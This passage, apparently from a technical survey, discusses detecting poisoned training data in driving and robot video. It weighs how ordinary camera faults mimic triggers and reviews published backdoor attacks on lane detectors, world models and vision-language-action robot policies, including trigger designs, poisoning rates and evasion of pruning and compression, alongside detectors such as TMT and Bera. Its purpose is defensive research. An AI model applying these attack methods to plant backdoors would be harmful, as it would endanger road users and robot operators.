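Both rates occur in the same dataset. For *nuScenes* (2019), Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues recorded driving scenes in Boston and Singapore at 12 frames per second but annotated only two frames per second. They list the Waymo Open Dataset, which Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues describe in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), as recorded and annotated at 10 frames per second. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) reduces its camera footage from 30 frames per second to 5 to match its lidar. The table applies the lamp-post example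 to each dataset, with focal lengths estimated from the published image widths and fields of view.

| Footage | Frames per second | Focal length | Shift of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, all camera frames | 12 | about 1,140 pixels | 15 pixels |
| nuScenes, annotated frames | 2 | about 1,140 pixels | 137 pixels |
| Waymo | 10 | about 2,040 pixels | 33 pixels |
| ROVR, as filmed | 30 | about 810 pixels | 4 pixels |
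| ROVR, after reduction | 5 | about 810 pixels | 28 pixels |

A team should therefore compare frames at the original rate, even if the model trains on fewer. Speed and distance matter as much as the frame rate. The average speed in nuScenes was only 16 km/h. At that speed and 12 frames per second, the post in the first example would shift by 5 pixels. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it would shift by 71 pixels once it is 10 metres away.

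Published averages don't show how well optical flow software handles a 150-pixel shift, because they combine errors on small and large shifts. The usual measure is endpoint error, the distance between the estimated and true displacement. *FlyingDrones* (2026) tested current methods on the motion of drones, and the two best had average errors of 1.56 and 1.58 pixels in the drone regions of 1,920 by 1,080 frames. *MegaFlow* (2026) presents a method specifically for large displacements, which suggests that they remain a separate problem.

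Even a warping error of 1.56 pixels would hide a faint trigger. Where brightness changes by 5 grey levels per pixel, that error leaves a residual of about 8 grey levels, while the time-distributed trigger changes the most altered part of the frame by only 2.1 grey levels.

The footage a flow method was tuned on matters too. *FlyingDrones* compares two versions of 12 families of flow methods, one tuned on Sintel, an animated film, and the other on KITTI driving footage. At the highest resolution, the Sintel version did better in nine families, with a median error reduction of 22%. Results on drones may not carry over to roads, but a team shouldn't assume the driving version is best for its archive. It should test both on trusted clips and then keep to one, because switching would change every residual.

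If the archive includes lidar and the vehicle's position, the team doesn't have to search for matching points. The equation above gives the new position of any stationary point whose distance is known, and a shift of 150 pixels is no harder to calculate than one of 17. This doesn't work for other moving vehicles, so the team still needs optical flow for those.

Shrinking the frames also makes the shifts smaller. When a 1,600-pixel-wide frame shrinks to 224 pixels, a 150-pixel shift becomes 21 pixels. Averaging about 50 original pixels into each new one cuts independent camera noise to roughly a seventh and leaves a coarse wave almost intact, but it can erase a fine pattern, so it makes sense to run the comparison at both sizes.

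### Points that appear and disappear

The warping check also assumes that every point in a frame was visible in the previous one. *Rethinking Dense Optical Flow without Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists frequent occlusions, thin structures and sharp motion boundaries as particular difficulties in KITTI, and the lamp post involves all three.

Suppose a parked van is 10 metres ahead, with its nearer edge 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, and a wall stands 40 metres ahead. As the car moves forward 1.25 metres, the edge of the van shifts outwards by 54 pixels and the wall behind it by 12, uncovering a strip of wall about 41 pixels wide. If the van is 2 metres tall, the strip covers 0.8% of a nuScenes frame, nearly the same share as the white square in Li and colleagues' experiment. Size alone therefore can't distinguish the strip uncovered by an ordinary parked van from a trigger.

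A common remedy is to estimate the flow forwards and backwards and ignore any point that doesn't return to where it started. This removes the strip of wall, but it may also remove a patch that jumps around the frame, because the patch has no matching point in the previous frame either. The team should record the ignored areas. These are expected along the edges of nearer objects, so one in the middle of an open road needs an explanation.

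Robots have the same problem at closer range. If a gripper is 10 centimetres from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a sideways movement of 5 millimetres shifts it by 30 pixels in the image and uncovers a strip of background equally wide. When the camera is mounted on the wrist, the gripper can stay in one place in the frame while the scene moves behind it, as a static patch would. A car's bonnet does the same at the bottom of the frame. The team can mask these regions but should inspect them separately, because a mask would also hide a trigger placed there.

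### Changing light

The cameras in nuScenes set their exposure automatically. If a car drives out from under a bridge and the camera reduces the brightness by 5%, a pixel with a value of 120 changes by 6 grey levels, almost three times as much as the time-distributed trigger would change it. The change affects the whole frame, so it also resembles a whole-frame colour trigger.

Software can correct for exposure by finding the gain g and offset b that best match the predicted frame to the real one:

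real frame ≈ g × predicted frame + b

It then measures only the remaining difference. But a whole-frame trigger also changes g or b, so the correction would remove the trigger along with the exposure change. The team should save g and b for every frame and colour, then plot them over time and inspect the curves. A change in exposure should affect red, green and blue in similar proportions, unlike the blue flicker that Guo and colleagues used.

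Lamps are harder to rule out because their flicker can interact with the frame rate. A lamp on a 50 Hz mains supply typically flickers 100 times per second. A camera running at 30 frames per second with a short exposure records this as a pattern that repeats every three frames. On a 60 Hz supply, the lamp flickers 120 times per second, exactly four times per frame, and the pattern disappears. If most night-time "clear road" clips come from countries with a 50 Hz supply, a frequency test on that class may find a suspicious peak even though no attacker was involved.

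Rain breaks several assumptions at once. Streaks are visible in one frame and gone in the next, wet roads reflect moving lights, and a drop on the lens stays still while the scene moves. In nuScenes, 19.4% of the annotated moments were in rain and 11.6% at night, so a team can't treat either as rare. Bad images may also make the optical flow software less accurate. *RobustSpring* (2025) tested 17 models for optical flow and related tasks on 20 kinds of image corruption and found them highly sensitive overall.

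### Rolling shutters and uneven timing

A camera with a rolling shutter records one row or column after another, so different parts of the frame show slightly different moments. If the camera takes 20 milliseconds to scan from top to bottom, the lamp post moves by about 4 pixels between the first row and the last, so it looks tilted. At constant speed, the tilt hardly changes from one frame to the next, and the flow software can treat it as part of the object's shape.

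Vibration causes more trouble. A rotation of 0.1 degrees shifts the picture by about 2 pixels at a focal length of 1,250 pixels. A camera that shakes 50 times per second completes a full cycle during the 20-millisecond scan, so the post looks wavy in the image, much as it would with the warp trigger. The Waymo cameras have rolling shutters, and their scanning mode can differ between scenes. Sun and colleagues supply the timing with each image and a method for correcting the effect, but the method assumes constant speed and rotation, which isn't true when the car hits a pothole.

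The time between frames can also vary in an unpoisoned recording. Caesar and colleagues took each nuScenes picture when the lidar, which rotates 20 times per second, swept past the centre of that camera's view. They spread 12 pictures per second as evenly as possible over the 20 rotations. Each gap has to last a whole number of rotations, so each second has eight gaps of 100 milliseconds and four of 50. In the first example, the lamp post would shift by 20 pixels over a long gap and 10 over a short one. A detector that assumes 12 equal gaps would measure the whole scene as repeatedly doubling its speed.

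Dividing each displacement by the actual time between frames corrects for uneven frame timing. If the supplier hasn't included timestamps, the team can look for a gap pattern that repeats across the archive. Frame-rate conversion also leaves such patterns. Software that converts 25 frames per second to 30 by repeating frames makes one frame in every six a copy, so a test for frame lag would flag every clip in an archive converted this way.

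### Faults that repeat across clips

Pooling many clips removes noise only if the noise differs between them. Dirt on a lens, faulty pixels and uneven sensor response stay in the same place in every clip from the same camera. Encoder settings can also leave a shared pattern. The images in both nuScenes and Waymo are JPEG files. JPEG compresses each image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the edges of those blocks form a grid that doesn't move with the scene.

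These patterns are harmless in a pooled test if they are equally common in the suspect class and the trusted reference. The test gives a false alarm when the mix of cameras differs. Suppose a dirty camera raises one measurement by 0.2 standard deviations and supplies 60% of the "clear road" clips but only 20% of the trusted clips. The class average then differs from the reference by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 standard deviations. With 4,000 independent clips and a much larger reference set, the difference is

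z = 0.08 × √4,000 ≈ 5.1

This exceeds the threshold of 4.6 for 10,000 frequencies. The dirt looks like a trigger present in 40% of the class.

To tell lens dirt from a trigger, the team can compare clips from the same camera. Dirt affects clips with every label and should disappear when someone cleans the lens, whereas a trigger should be concentrated in clips with the target label. The team can also estimate each camera's fixed pattern and subtract it from clips in the suspect class. Estimating the pattern only from clips with other labels reduces the risk of subtracting part of the trigger.

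### How far ordinary faults change a model's output

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained eight video models on clean clips and tested them on clips with 12 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. They used two datasets, Mini Kinetics, whose 200 classes a model can often recognise from objects and backgrounds, and Mini SSV2, whose 87 classes depend more on movement. The table gives accuracy for two of the models, averaged over the five strengths.

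| Condition | I3D, Mini Kinetics | I3D, Mini SSV2 | TimeSformer, Mini Kinetics | TimeSformer, Mini SSV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.5% | 58.5% | 82.2% | 60.5% |
| Rain | 50.5% | 30.5% | 70.5% | 52.2% |
| Motion blur | 56.5% | 36.3% | 70.8% | 45.1% |
| Bit errors | 59.4% | 44.3% | 71.5% | 46.7% |
| Packet loss | 62.9% | 51.3% | 75.4% | 52.0% |
| Frame-rate conversion | 68.9% | 49.0% | 81.1% | 57.1% |

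The datasets differ most clearly under frame-rate conversion, which lowered the eight networks' accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on Mini Kinetics and by 3.4 to 11.9 on Mini SSV2. The published tests of detectors on poisoned video mostly used UCF-101. If models can recognise many of its actions from the background, these tests may understate how often ordinary timing faults would disturb a detector on driving or robot data, where labels often depend on movement.

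The table also gives a rough estimate of how many false alarms to expect. If a team used I3D as the trusted model on Mini SSV2 and flagged every clip whose label differed from the model's prediction, it would flag 41.5% of correctly labelled clean clips and 63.7% of correctly labelled clips with motion blur. A team that reviewed the strongest disagreements first would spend much of its time on blurred clips. It would do better to rank each clip against others with similar blur.

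Rain had the largest effect on some networks and a modest one on others. On Mini SSV2, it reduced the accuracy of TAM, which processes frames mainly as still images, from 61.8% to 19.2%, while TimeSformer lost 8.3 points. A threshold chosen for one network in dry weather may therefore be useless for another in the rain.

### Small delays between camera and lidar

Lidar can help find missing annotations, but only if it records the same moment as the camera. Sun and colleagues report a timing error between −6 and 7 milliseconds in the Waymo recordings, with 99.7% confidence. An object with a relative speed of 15 metres per second moves about 10 centimetres in 7 milliseconds, which is rarely enough to confuse two vehicles. During a delay of one frame at 10 frames per second, it moves 1.5 metres.

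*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) measures how such delays affect models that combine both sensors. Its attack, DejaVu, makes old sensor data appear current without changing the data. The experiments applied the delays to test recordings without retraining the models, so they measure sensitivity to timing, not poisoning.

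On KITTI, the detector MVXNet had a mean average precision (maximum 100) of 84.1 for cars and 87.6 for pedestrians. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced these scores to 9.7 and 34.2, while delaying the camera by as many as five frames had almost no effect. On nuScenes, BEVFusion's score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with a one-frame lidar delay and to 82.2 with a one-frame camera delay. BEVFusion's scores hardly changed when the delay grew from one frame to five, which is surprising because a scan five frames old should match the scene less well. MVXNet's scores are easier to interpret because they keep falling as the lidar delay grows.

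Detailed results from Shahriar and colleagues show the opposite pattern for a system that tracks cars on KITTI. It tolerated lidar delays but not camera delays. Tracking accuracy falls when the system misses a car, detects one that isn't there, or mistakes one car for another, which is counted as an identity switch.

| Camera delay in frames | Tracking accuracy | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|
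| 0 | 82.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 72.4% | 33 |
| 2 | 42.9% | 55 |
| 3 | 22.1% | 78 |
| 5 | 7.3% | 107 |

When both sensors were five frames late, accuracy was still 80.9%. The tracker's accuracy depended on how far the camera lagged behind the lidar. If a team uses such a tracker to check labels, one badly set clock could make the camera late throughout a batch of recordings and produce hundreds of broken tracks and apparent contradictions. The team should measure the camera's lag in each recording before it examines any labels.

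Timestamps are a good start. *Velocity Driven Vision* (2024) explains that the nuScenes cameras take their pictures in a fixed order as the lidar turns, so the time differences between the pictures are predictable. The order of the radar readings varies, so a team has to look up the time of each one. Timestamps can be wrong or forged. Shahriar and colleagues note that PercepGuard would not detect a replayed lidar scan if the objects in it moved plausibly.

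The recordings provide another check. When a car turns, the whole picture shifts sideways at the same moment as the steering and rotation readings change. The team can plot the shift and the readings over time, then slide one curve along the other to find the delay at which they match best. nuScenes includes speed, acceleration and steering data that would make this possible. The method needs a turn or a bump, because the curves have no changes to line up when a car drives straight at constant speed.

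### Testing whether a fault follows a label

Triggers are hardest to separate from these faults when they are real faults themselves, such as frame lag and motion blur. In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, clustering and STRIP failed to detect these triggers. Pruning, a repair method that removes the parts of a network least active on clean clips, also failed. It reduced accuracy on clean clips to chance, while the attack success rate stayed very high.

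A better frame comparison could find every lagging clip in the archive without showing which ones an attacker made, so the team has to test whether the fault correlates with a label.

A simple comparison between labels can make a camera fault look like poisoning. For example, camera A might be old and lag in 20% of its clips, whatever it films, while camera B lags in only 2%. If camera A happened to film most of the empty roads, lag would be more common in clips with that label even though nobody had poisoned them.

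| | "Clear road" clips with lag | Other clips with lag |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Camera B | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both cameras | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

In the bottom row, lag is almost three times as common in "clear road" clips, a difference of 7.7 standard errors, but there is no difference within each camera. The camera is a confounder because it affects both how often the fault occurs and which label a clip receives. Routes and weather can be confounders too.

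The remedy is to divide the clips into groups with the same camera, route and weather, and compare labels only within a group. If a group has N clips, of which K have the fault and n have the suspect label, the expected number with both is

E = nK / N

If O is the number that actually have both, the team adds up the differences over all groups and divides by their standard error:

V = n(N − n)K(N − K) / (N²(N − 1))

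z = Σ(O − E) / √ΣV

Statisticians call this the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. In the example, O equals E for both cameras, so z is 0.

Now suppose an attacker poisons 1.5% of the 2,000 clips by adding a lag to 30 of camera B's "clear road" clips that had none. Camera B now has 34 lagging "clear road" clips, but the formula predicts 10. z is 4.2 over both cameras and 8.7 for camera B alone, so the team should check each group as well as the total, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra tests.

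As in a pooled test, the team should count recordings instead of clips when many clips come from the same recording. Ten cameras, 20 routes and three kinds of weather make 600 groups, so an archive of 10,000 clips would have only about 17 clips per group on average. Groups this small are hard to test, so the team may have to combine similar routes.

Some image faults are also more common under one label without any poisoning. Hard braking shakes the camera, so clips labelled "emergency stop" will contain more motion blur than others from the same camera on the same road. A robot arm that moves quickly to catch an object will also blur the picture. Grouping clips by speed and acceleration as well would account for much of this blur, but it would make it harder to detect an attacker who adds blur mainly to clips with fast motion.

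If a camera filmed only empty roads, the test can't help. Every clip in that group has the same label, so O and E are always equal and the group adds nothing to z. The model may still learn to treat that camera's lag as a sign of a clear road. The team needs to either add clips of other scenes from the same camera or leave the group out of training.

Another option is to break the association by adding the same fault to randomly chosen clips with other labels until it is equally common under every label. This has not been tested against these triggers, and it may reduce accuracy. When Yi and colleagues trained a network on clips that all had motion blur, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 75.7% on blurred clips but fell from 78.9% to 71.3% on clean ones. With bit errors, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.4% on damaged clips and fell by only 1.1 points on clean ones. Damaging a small share of the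 clips would probably reduce accuracy less, but the model would still learn the attacker's rule to some extent from mislabelled clips.

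## Triggers made of real objects and events in driving and robot data

In video from a moving car, a traffic cone grows, shifts and changes brightness along with the road around it. Optical flow predicts this change as well as the rest of the scene, so the cone doesn't stand out in the warping residual. Averaging many clips won't reveal it either, because its size and position differ from clip to clip.

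That leaves the link between the object and the output the model learns from the clip. In driving data, the output may be a set of lane lines or the next few frames. In robot data, it is usually an action. A team has to look for an object paired with an output that the rest of the recording doesn't support.

If an attacker films a real object, the recording is consistent across frames and sensors. Editing the object into an existing recording gives the defender more to check, because the attacker has to make it match in every frame and in the data from every other sensor.

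### A rider who vanishes

The trigger in *BadDreamer* is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. The attack edits the rider into the four context frames of a nuScenes clip, with a size, position and lighting that suit the scene. Because the next four frames are unedited, the model learns to predict that this rider disappears and leaves a clear road. A separate model, trained on clean driving paths, then plans the car's path from the first model's internal representation of the future.

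The table shows the results when the rider was visible in all four context frames. A plan counts as unsafe if the car continues when it should slow down, give way or stop.

| Training data | Rider missing from all four predicted frames | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The number of test clips used to calculate these rates is unclear. The paper lists 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%. The experiment measured planned paths rather than collisions.

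Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the backdoor, since the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both picture quality and path error. Tests with objects similar to the trigger might have revealed it, because a rider in blue disappeared in 34.2% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%, about twice the clean model's rate for the yellow rider. A team that tests a finished model with many kinds of road user could therefore get a warning without guessing the exact trigger.

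*BadDreamer* tests no defence, but its poisoned clips seem to have a weakness at the boundary between context and future, where the rider suddenly disappears. Suppose the frames are half a second apart, the car drives at 16 km/h and the rider approaches at 18 km/h. A rider 20 metres away in the last context frame should be about 15 metres away in the next frame. With a nuScenes front camera, a 1.7-metre rider should grow from 97 pixels tall to about 127.

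A team could track every road user through the context frames and flag any that disappear when they should still be visible. It would have to exclude those close enough to pass the camera between frames and those that could have gone behind a vehicle. The team could also check the full recording, because the rider suddenly appears in it as well as disappearing. In a 39-frame example in the paper, the attack altered only four frames.

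Lidar might also expose the edit, because the attack changes only camera images and the lidar scan should contain no points where the rider appears to be. This is the reverse of the missing-annotation check, in which lidar shows an object that the annotations omit. Neither check has a measured detection rate on these clips, and an attacker could pass both by filming a real rider turning into a side street.

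### Traffic cones and false lanes

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as a trigger, one upright and one lying on its side, in the next lane near the boundary. They searched common driving datasets and did not find this arrangement, so the trigger is natural but rare.

They worked with TuSimple, a collection of road clips with 20 frames each, of which only the last has lane annotations. The training set has 3,626 annotated images. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of these and redrew a lane boundary in the wrong direction. A lane detector outputs lines instead of a class, so they measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. These are the average errors on images with the cones:

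| Lane detector | No poison | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty poisoned images, only 0.55% of the training set, caused most of the attack's effect. On images without cones, the poisoned detectors were accurate to within 2.8 degrees on average. The researchers also tested their attacks on two real vehicles, and one vehicle misidentified a right turn as a left turn and hit trees beside the road.

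A variant of the attack hides the false annotation from reviewers. The stored image might show a right-hand bend with correct lane lines and no cones. When the training software shrinks the image, it becomes a picture of a left-hand bend with cones, but the annotation still describes a right-hand bend. This attack produced average errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. To detect the mismatch, a reviewer has to look at the resized image or have software compare it with the stored one.

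Han and colleagues did not test STRIP or Neural Cleanse because they judged that neither applies to lane detectors, which have no classes. They tried fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by further training. Light pruning left the backdoor working, and heavier pruning ruined the detector on all images. In their example, a median filter meant to undo the resizing trick did not remove the trigger. They suggest cropping or rotating images before resizing, but leave that for future work.

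None of these defences uses the rest of the clip. If an attacker alters only the annotated frame, the cones appear in frame 20 but not in frame 19, and comparing the two would reveal them. A team could also run a trusted lane detector on every training image and compare its lines with the annotation. Clean detectors were within about three degrees of the annotations on average, so a boundary redrawn by 20 degrees should stand out. This check will miss the hidden variant unless it uses the resized images.

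### Manoeuvres, boxes and masks

An event, such as one car braking while another changes lane, can also be a trigger. Models that predict where road users will go often learn from tracks, and every track in a poisoned clip can be physically possible. The only sign of poisoning is then an unusual link between the manoeuvres and the path that follows.

Suppose a team sorts movements into ten kinds and looks at three vehicles at a time, which gives 1,000 combinations. One combination occurs in 40 clips. In trusted data from similar roads, 10% of such clips end with the observed car turning left, so the team expects four left turns. If it finds 20, chance is a very poor explanation, even after correcting for 1,000 tests. The road layout may still explain the excess, because drivers react to each other and to junctions, so the team should compare clips from the same junction before blaming an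 attacker. A longer or more precisely timed sequence would need many more categories, and most would contain too few clips to test.

In tracking data, the annotation is a box around one object in each frame, and in segmentation data it is a mask, or outline. A false annotation that begins partway through a clip has to leave the object. Software can move each mask along the optical flow and measure how well it overlaps the next frame's mask. If the overlap stays near 90% for ten frames and then drops to zero while the object is still visible, someone should check the clip. An annotation that follows the wrong object from the first frame would pass this check, so the team would also have to compare that object with the one the annotator was asked to follow. This proposal is based on the structure of the data and has not been tested as a defence against poisoned trackers or segmentation models.

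### How little poison a robot needs

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or program steering a robot through a task. A demonstration usually contains video, the instruction, the robot's joint positions and the commands that moved the robot.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used a word in the instruction as the trigger, so the video need not contain any trace of it. They trained smolVLA, a small open model, on 320 clean demonstrations of a pick-and-place task. Adding three poisoned demonstrations reduced the robot's success to 0% whenever the instruction contained the word, and the arm locked in one position. A single poisoned demonstration reduced success to 6.7%. Without the word, success stayed at about 50%.

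This attack is much harder to detect than those on the video classifiers in earlier sections. A screen that caught two of the three poisoned demonstrations would have a detection rate of 67%, but the one it missed could still disable the robot.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, wanted the robot to complete a different task from the one in the instruction. Their trigger is an object on the table. When it is present, the robot should pick it up and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction asks for. They compared their attack with two earlier ones, GoBA, which also uses an object, and BackdoorVLA-VT, which combines an object with words. All three poisoned 1% of the demonstrations. These results are for a model called OpenVLA-OFT on one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated test of robot manipulation:

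| Training | Attacker's task completed | Original task failed when triggered | Original task completed without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 5.6% | 97.6% |
| GoBA | 7.6% | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| BackdoorVLA-VT | 14.8% | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 86.4% | 96.2% | 95.2% |

The 86.4% comes from an attacker who controls the training as well as the data. The attacker uses the model to adjust the object's appearance and trains separate parts of the network on clean and poisoned demonstrations. A supplier who can only add demonstrations is closer to the two earlier attacks, although a well-designed object may help a lot. When Huang and colleagues kept their optimised object but trained on all the data together, the attacker's task succeeded 68.8% of the time. That run may still have used some of their special training objectives, so ordinary training could give a lower rate.

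An attack can do harm even when it has a low success rate at the attacker's task. Both earlier attacks made the robot fail its original task in most triggered trials. The robots nearly always approached the trigger object, but many then failed to lift, carry or place it. This suggests an easy test of a finished model, in which a tester puts unfamiliar objects on the table and checks whether the arm moves towards one that the instruction doesn't mention.

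Huang and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. With the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the original task in 72. Without the trigger, it completed the original task in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for a robot trained only on clean data.

They tested ways to weaken the backdoor but did not test any that filter the demonstrations. The attacker's task still succeeded in 73.4% of simulated trials after 5,000 steps of further training on clean data, 75.2% with JPEG compression of the camera images, and 72.6% with blurring. All three methods also reduced success at the original task by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points.

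### A trigger in the arm's starting position

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a particular set of starting joint angles in a robot arm as the trigger. A maintenance technician could set these angles during routine calibration. The attacker alters the training data but needs no access to the model. The paper reports an attack success rate above 90% on five models and five real tasks, where success means that the robot fails its task. It also reports that the attack still worked after fine-pruning and image compression.

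There is no foreign object to find in the picture. The camera may still see the arm, but the paper notes that a large change in the arm's position looks unrealistic, so the attack searches for a small one. An image check is therefore unlikely to detect the trigger, though some images might show it.

The joint readings are a better place to look. A six-joint arm gives six starting angles per demonstration. For each joint, let sᵢ be the starting angle, μᵢ its average in trusted demonstrations and σᵢ its standard deviation. If the joints vary independently, a simple measure of how unusual the start is would be

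d² = Σ ((sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Suppose clean starting angles vary by one degree and the trigger shifts all six joints by two degrees. Then d² = 6 × 2² = 24. If the clean angles follow a bell curve, only about one clean demonstration in 2,000 would score that high. With a shift of one degree, d² is 6, and 42% of clean demonstrations would score higher.

To detect a shift that small, the team would have to compare demonstrations with one another. Poisoned ones should start from nearly the same angles and end in failure, while clean ones should start from more varied angles and mostly succeed. Even a small shift would be obvious in laboratories that return the arm to the same position before every demonstration, but it would be hidden in those that vary the start on purpose.

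### Detecting a backdoor while the robot runs

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a robot policy while it runs. The detector needs access to the model's internal values and some rollouts known to contain no trigger. A rollout is one attempt at a task, during which the policy repeatedly takes in new images and chooses the next few movements.

The model converts its images and instruction into tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. *TMT* learns what the tokens look like in trusted rollouts. During training, it mixes the tokens X with random noise, and a small network f learns to predict the noise minus X. When there is no noise in the mixture, the best prediction for familiar tokens is simply −X, because random noise averages to zero. The token score is therefore

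score = ‖X + f(X, c)‖² / number of values in X

where c is the average token from the previous step. If X is (1, 2) and the network predicts (−0.9, −2.1), the score is 0.01. If an unfamiliar X of (4, −1) leads to a prediction of (−2, 0), the score is 2.5.

Another network checks how the tokens change inside the model. If H is the set of tokens at one layer and H′ the set at the next, it tries to predict

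Δ = (H′ − H) / σ

from H alone, where σ is the usual size of the change. *TMT* averages the largest errors over the tokens. It raises an alarm if either this error or the token score passes a threshold set on trusted rollouts.

The detector monitors only one pair of layers, and it cannot select that pair until a rollout of a familiar task has both an unusual token score and unusual changes between layers. It then selects the pair with the largest deviation. The results on unfamiliar tasks were obtained after this selection.

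The main tests used the GoBA, BadVLA and DropVLA attacks. In BadVLA, a white patch makes the robot fail, and in DropVLA, a red dot together with the word "carefully" makes the gripper open. The false alarm rate is the share of clean rollouts with at least one alarm.

| Attack | Unfamiliar tasks: detected | False alarms | Familiar tasks: detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 1.6% |
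| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.25% |

GoBA is hard to detect because the robot moves normally while pursuing the wrong goal. On unfamiliar tasks, the token score alone found only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts, and nearly all detections came from changes between layers. A team that has never seen an incident would not know which layers to watch.

In a GoBA test on a real robot arm, *TMT* and RND, a simpler detector that used only the robot's joint readings, both caught every triggered rollout without a false alarm on two unfamiliar tasks. The real-arm test was probably much easier than the simulated GoBA test, where RND caught 0.57% of triggered rollouts and raised false alarms on 37.43% of clean ones.

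The paper also retrains the policy to give the same action with and without the trigger. Retraining raised the policy's success rate under attack from almost zero to more than 92%, but it requires recordings that contain the trigger, which a team searching for unknown poison doesn't have.

*TMT* was built for use on robots in operation and was not tested on training demonstrations. A team could try it on them by training a policy on the suspect data, feeding each demonstration through the policy and recording the token score. The team would need trusted demonstrations of every task, but could then expect results closer to those for familiar tasks. At the GoBA rates, a set of 495 clean and five poisoned demonstrations would produce about three false alarms, and the chance of catching all five poisoned demonstrations would be 79% if misses are independent. Those numbers are optimistic because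 the policy has already trained on the poisoned demonstrations, so their scores may look normal.

### Finding and erasing the trigger in an image

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bera, a method that tries to remove the trigger from the camera image before the robot acts. Bera relies on how a trigger affects a backdoored model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the others. When a trigger is present, attention changes little in the early layers, but in later layers it shifts from the object the robot should handle to the trigger.

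Bera works in four steps:

1. It collects final-layer image tokens from successful clean episodes and calculates their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together.
2. For each token b in a new image, it calculates the distance (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ) and marks tokens above a threshold as unusual.
3. In the middle and later layers, it sorts image tokens into six groups by the attention they receive and selects the group with the most. A token is suspicious only if it is in this group in at least one layer and is also unusual.
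4. It hides the suspicious parts of the image, fills them in with a separate decoder and gives the repaired image to the robot.

The distance in the second step gives less weight to features that naturally vary more. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a token that is 3 away from the average in both gets 3²/1² + 3²/3² = 10. The first feature contributes nine times as much as the second because a deviation of 3 is much rarer for it.

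Li, Fu and colleagues tested two models on four real tasks with a checkerboard trigger that covered 10% of the view. They poisoned 30% of the data, far more than the 1% in the attacks on LIBERO. The Bera defence cut the attack's success rate from 90–97% of trials to 3–13%. Success on clean trials fell by at most 3.33 percentage points, or one trial in 30. DeDe, an earlier method that hides random parts of the image, left attack success between 20% and 63%, so finding the right area matters.

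The robot did not always complete its task after the attack was stopped. On one model, it did so in only 74% of repaired trials on average. Bera also did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which suited the scene better than a checkerboard or a circular block. This is a concern because a good scene-based trigger is an object that belongs in the scene.

Bera has not been tested on training demonstrations either. Its first three steps could help there, because they identify a suspicious area of the image rather than only flagging a recording. A team could crop these areas from all demonstrations and check whether the same object appears repeatedly.

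A yes-or-no rule would not work, though. With a 1% false-positive rate, a model that divides each image into 196 tokens would mark about two tokens per clean frame. The attention step would remove some of them, but a demonstration can have hundreds of frames, so others would probably remain. The team would have to rank demonstrations by how often the same area is suspicious. It would also need clean episodes that it had checked itself, because a successful episode may still contain a trigger. A trigger in the joint angles or the instruction would leave no area of the image to cut out.

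### Checking demonstrations before training

Some poisoned demonstrations don't match their own records, and a team can check for such mismatches without training a model. These checks are based on how the attacks alter the data, but no one has measured their detection rates.

The most useful check is probably to test whether each demonstration achieves what its instruction asks for. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, the instruction stays the same while the arm moves a different object to the plate. Simulators can usually test success automatically, so a team can run that test on the final state of every demonstration. For real recordings, one reviewer can describe what the arm did without seeing the instruction, and another can compare the description with the instruction. Failed demonstrations may have innocent causes, but a team that wants the robot to learn the task has little reason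 to keep them without marking them as failures.

Another check compares commands with movement. *TMT* describes DropVLA as relabelling selected actions. If the log contains a command to open the gripper while the video and joint readings show that it stays closed around a cup, the command is wrong. For the other joints, a team can predict the next position from the current position and the command:

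error = recorded next position − predicted next position

If a joint is at 30 degrees, the command should move it to 32, and the next reading is 28, the error is 4 degrees, which is far too large if normal errors are around 0.3. Motors respond with a delay, so comparing several steps at once is safer. If an attacker steers a real robot through the wrong task, the resulting data would pass this check but fail the comparison with the instruction.

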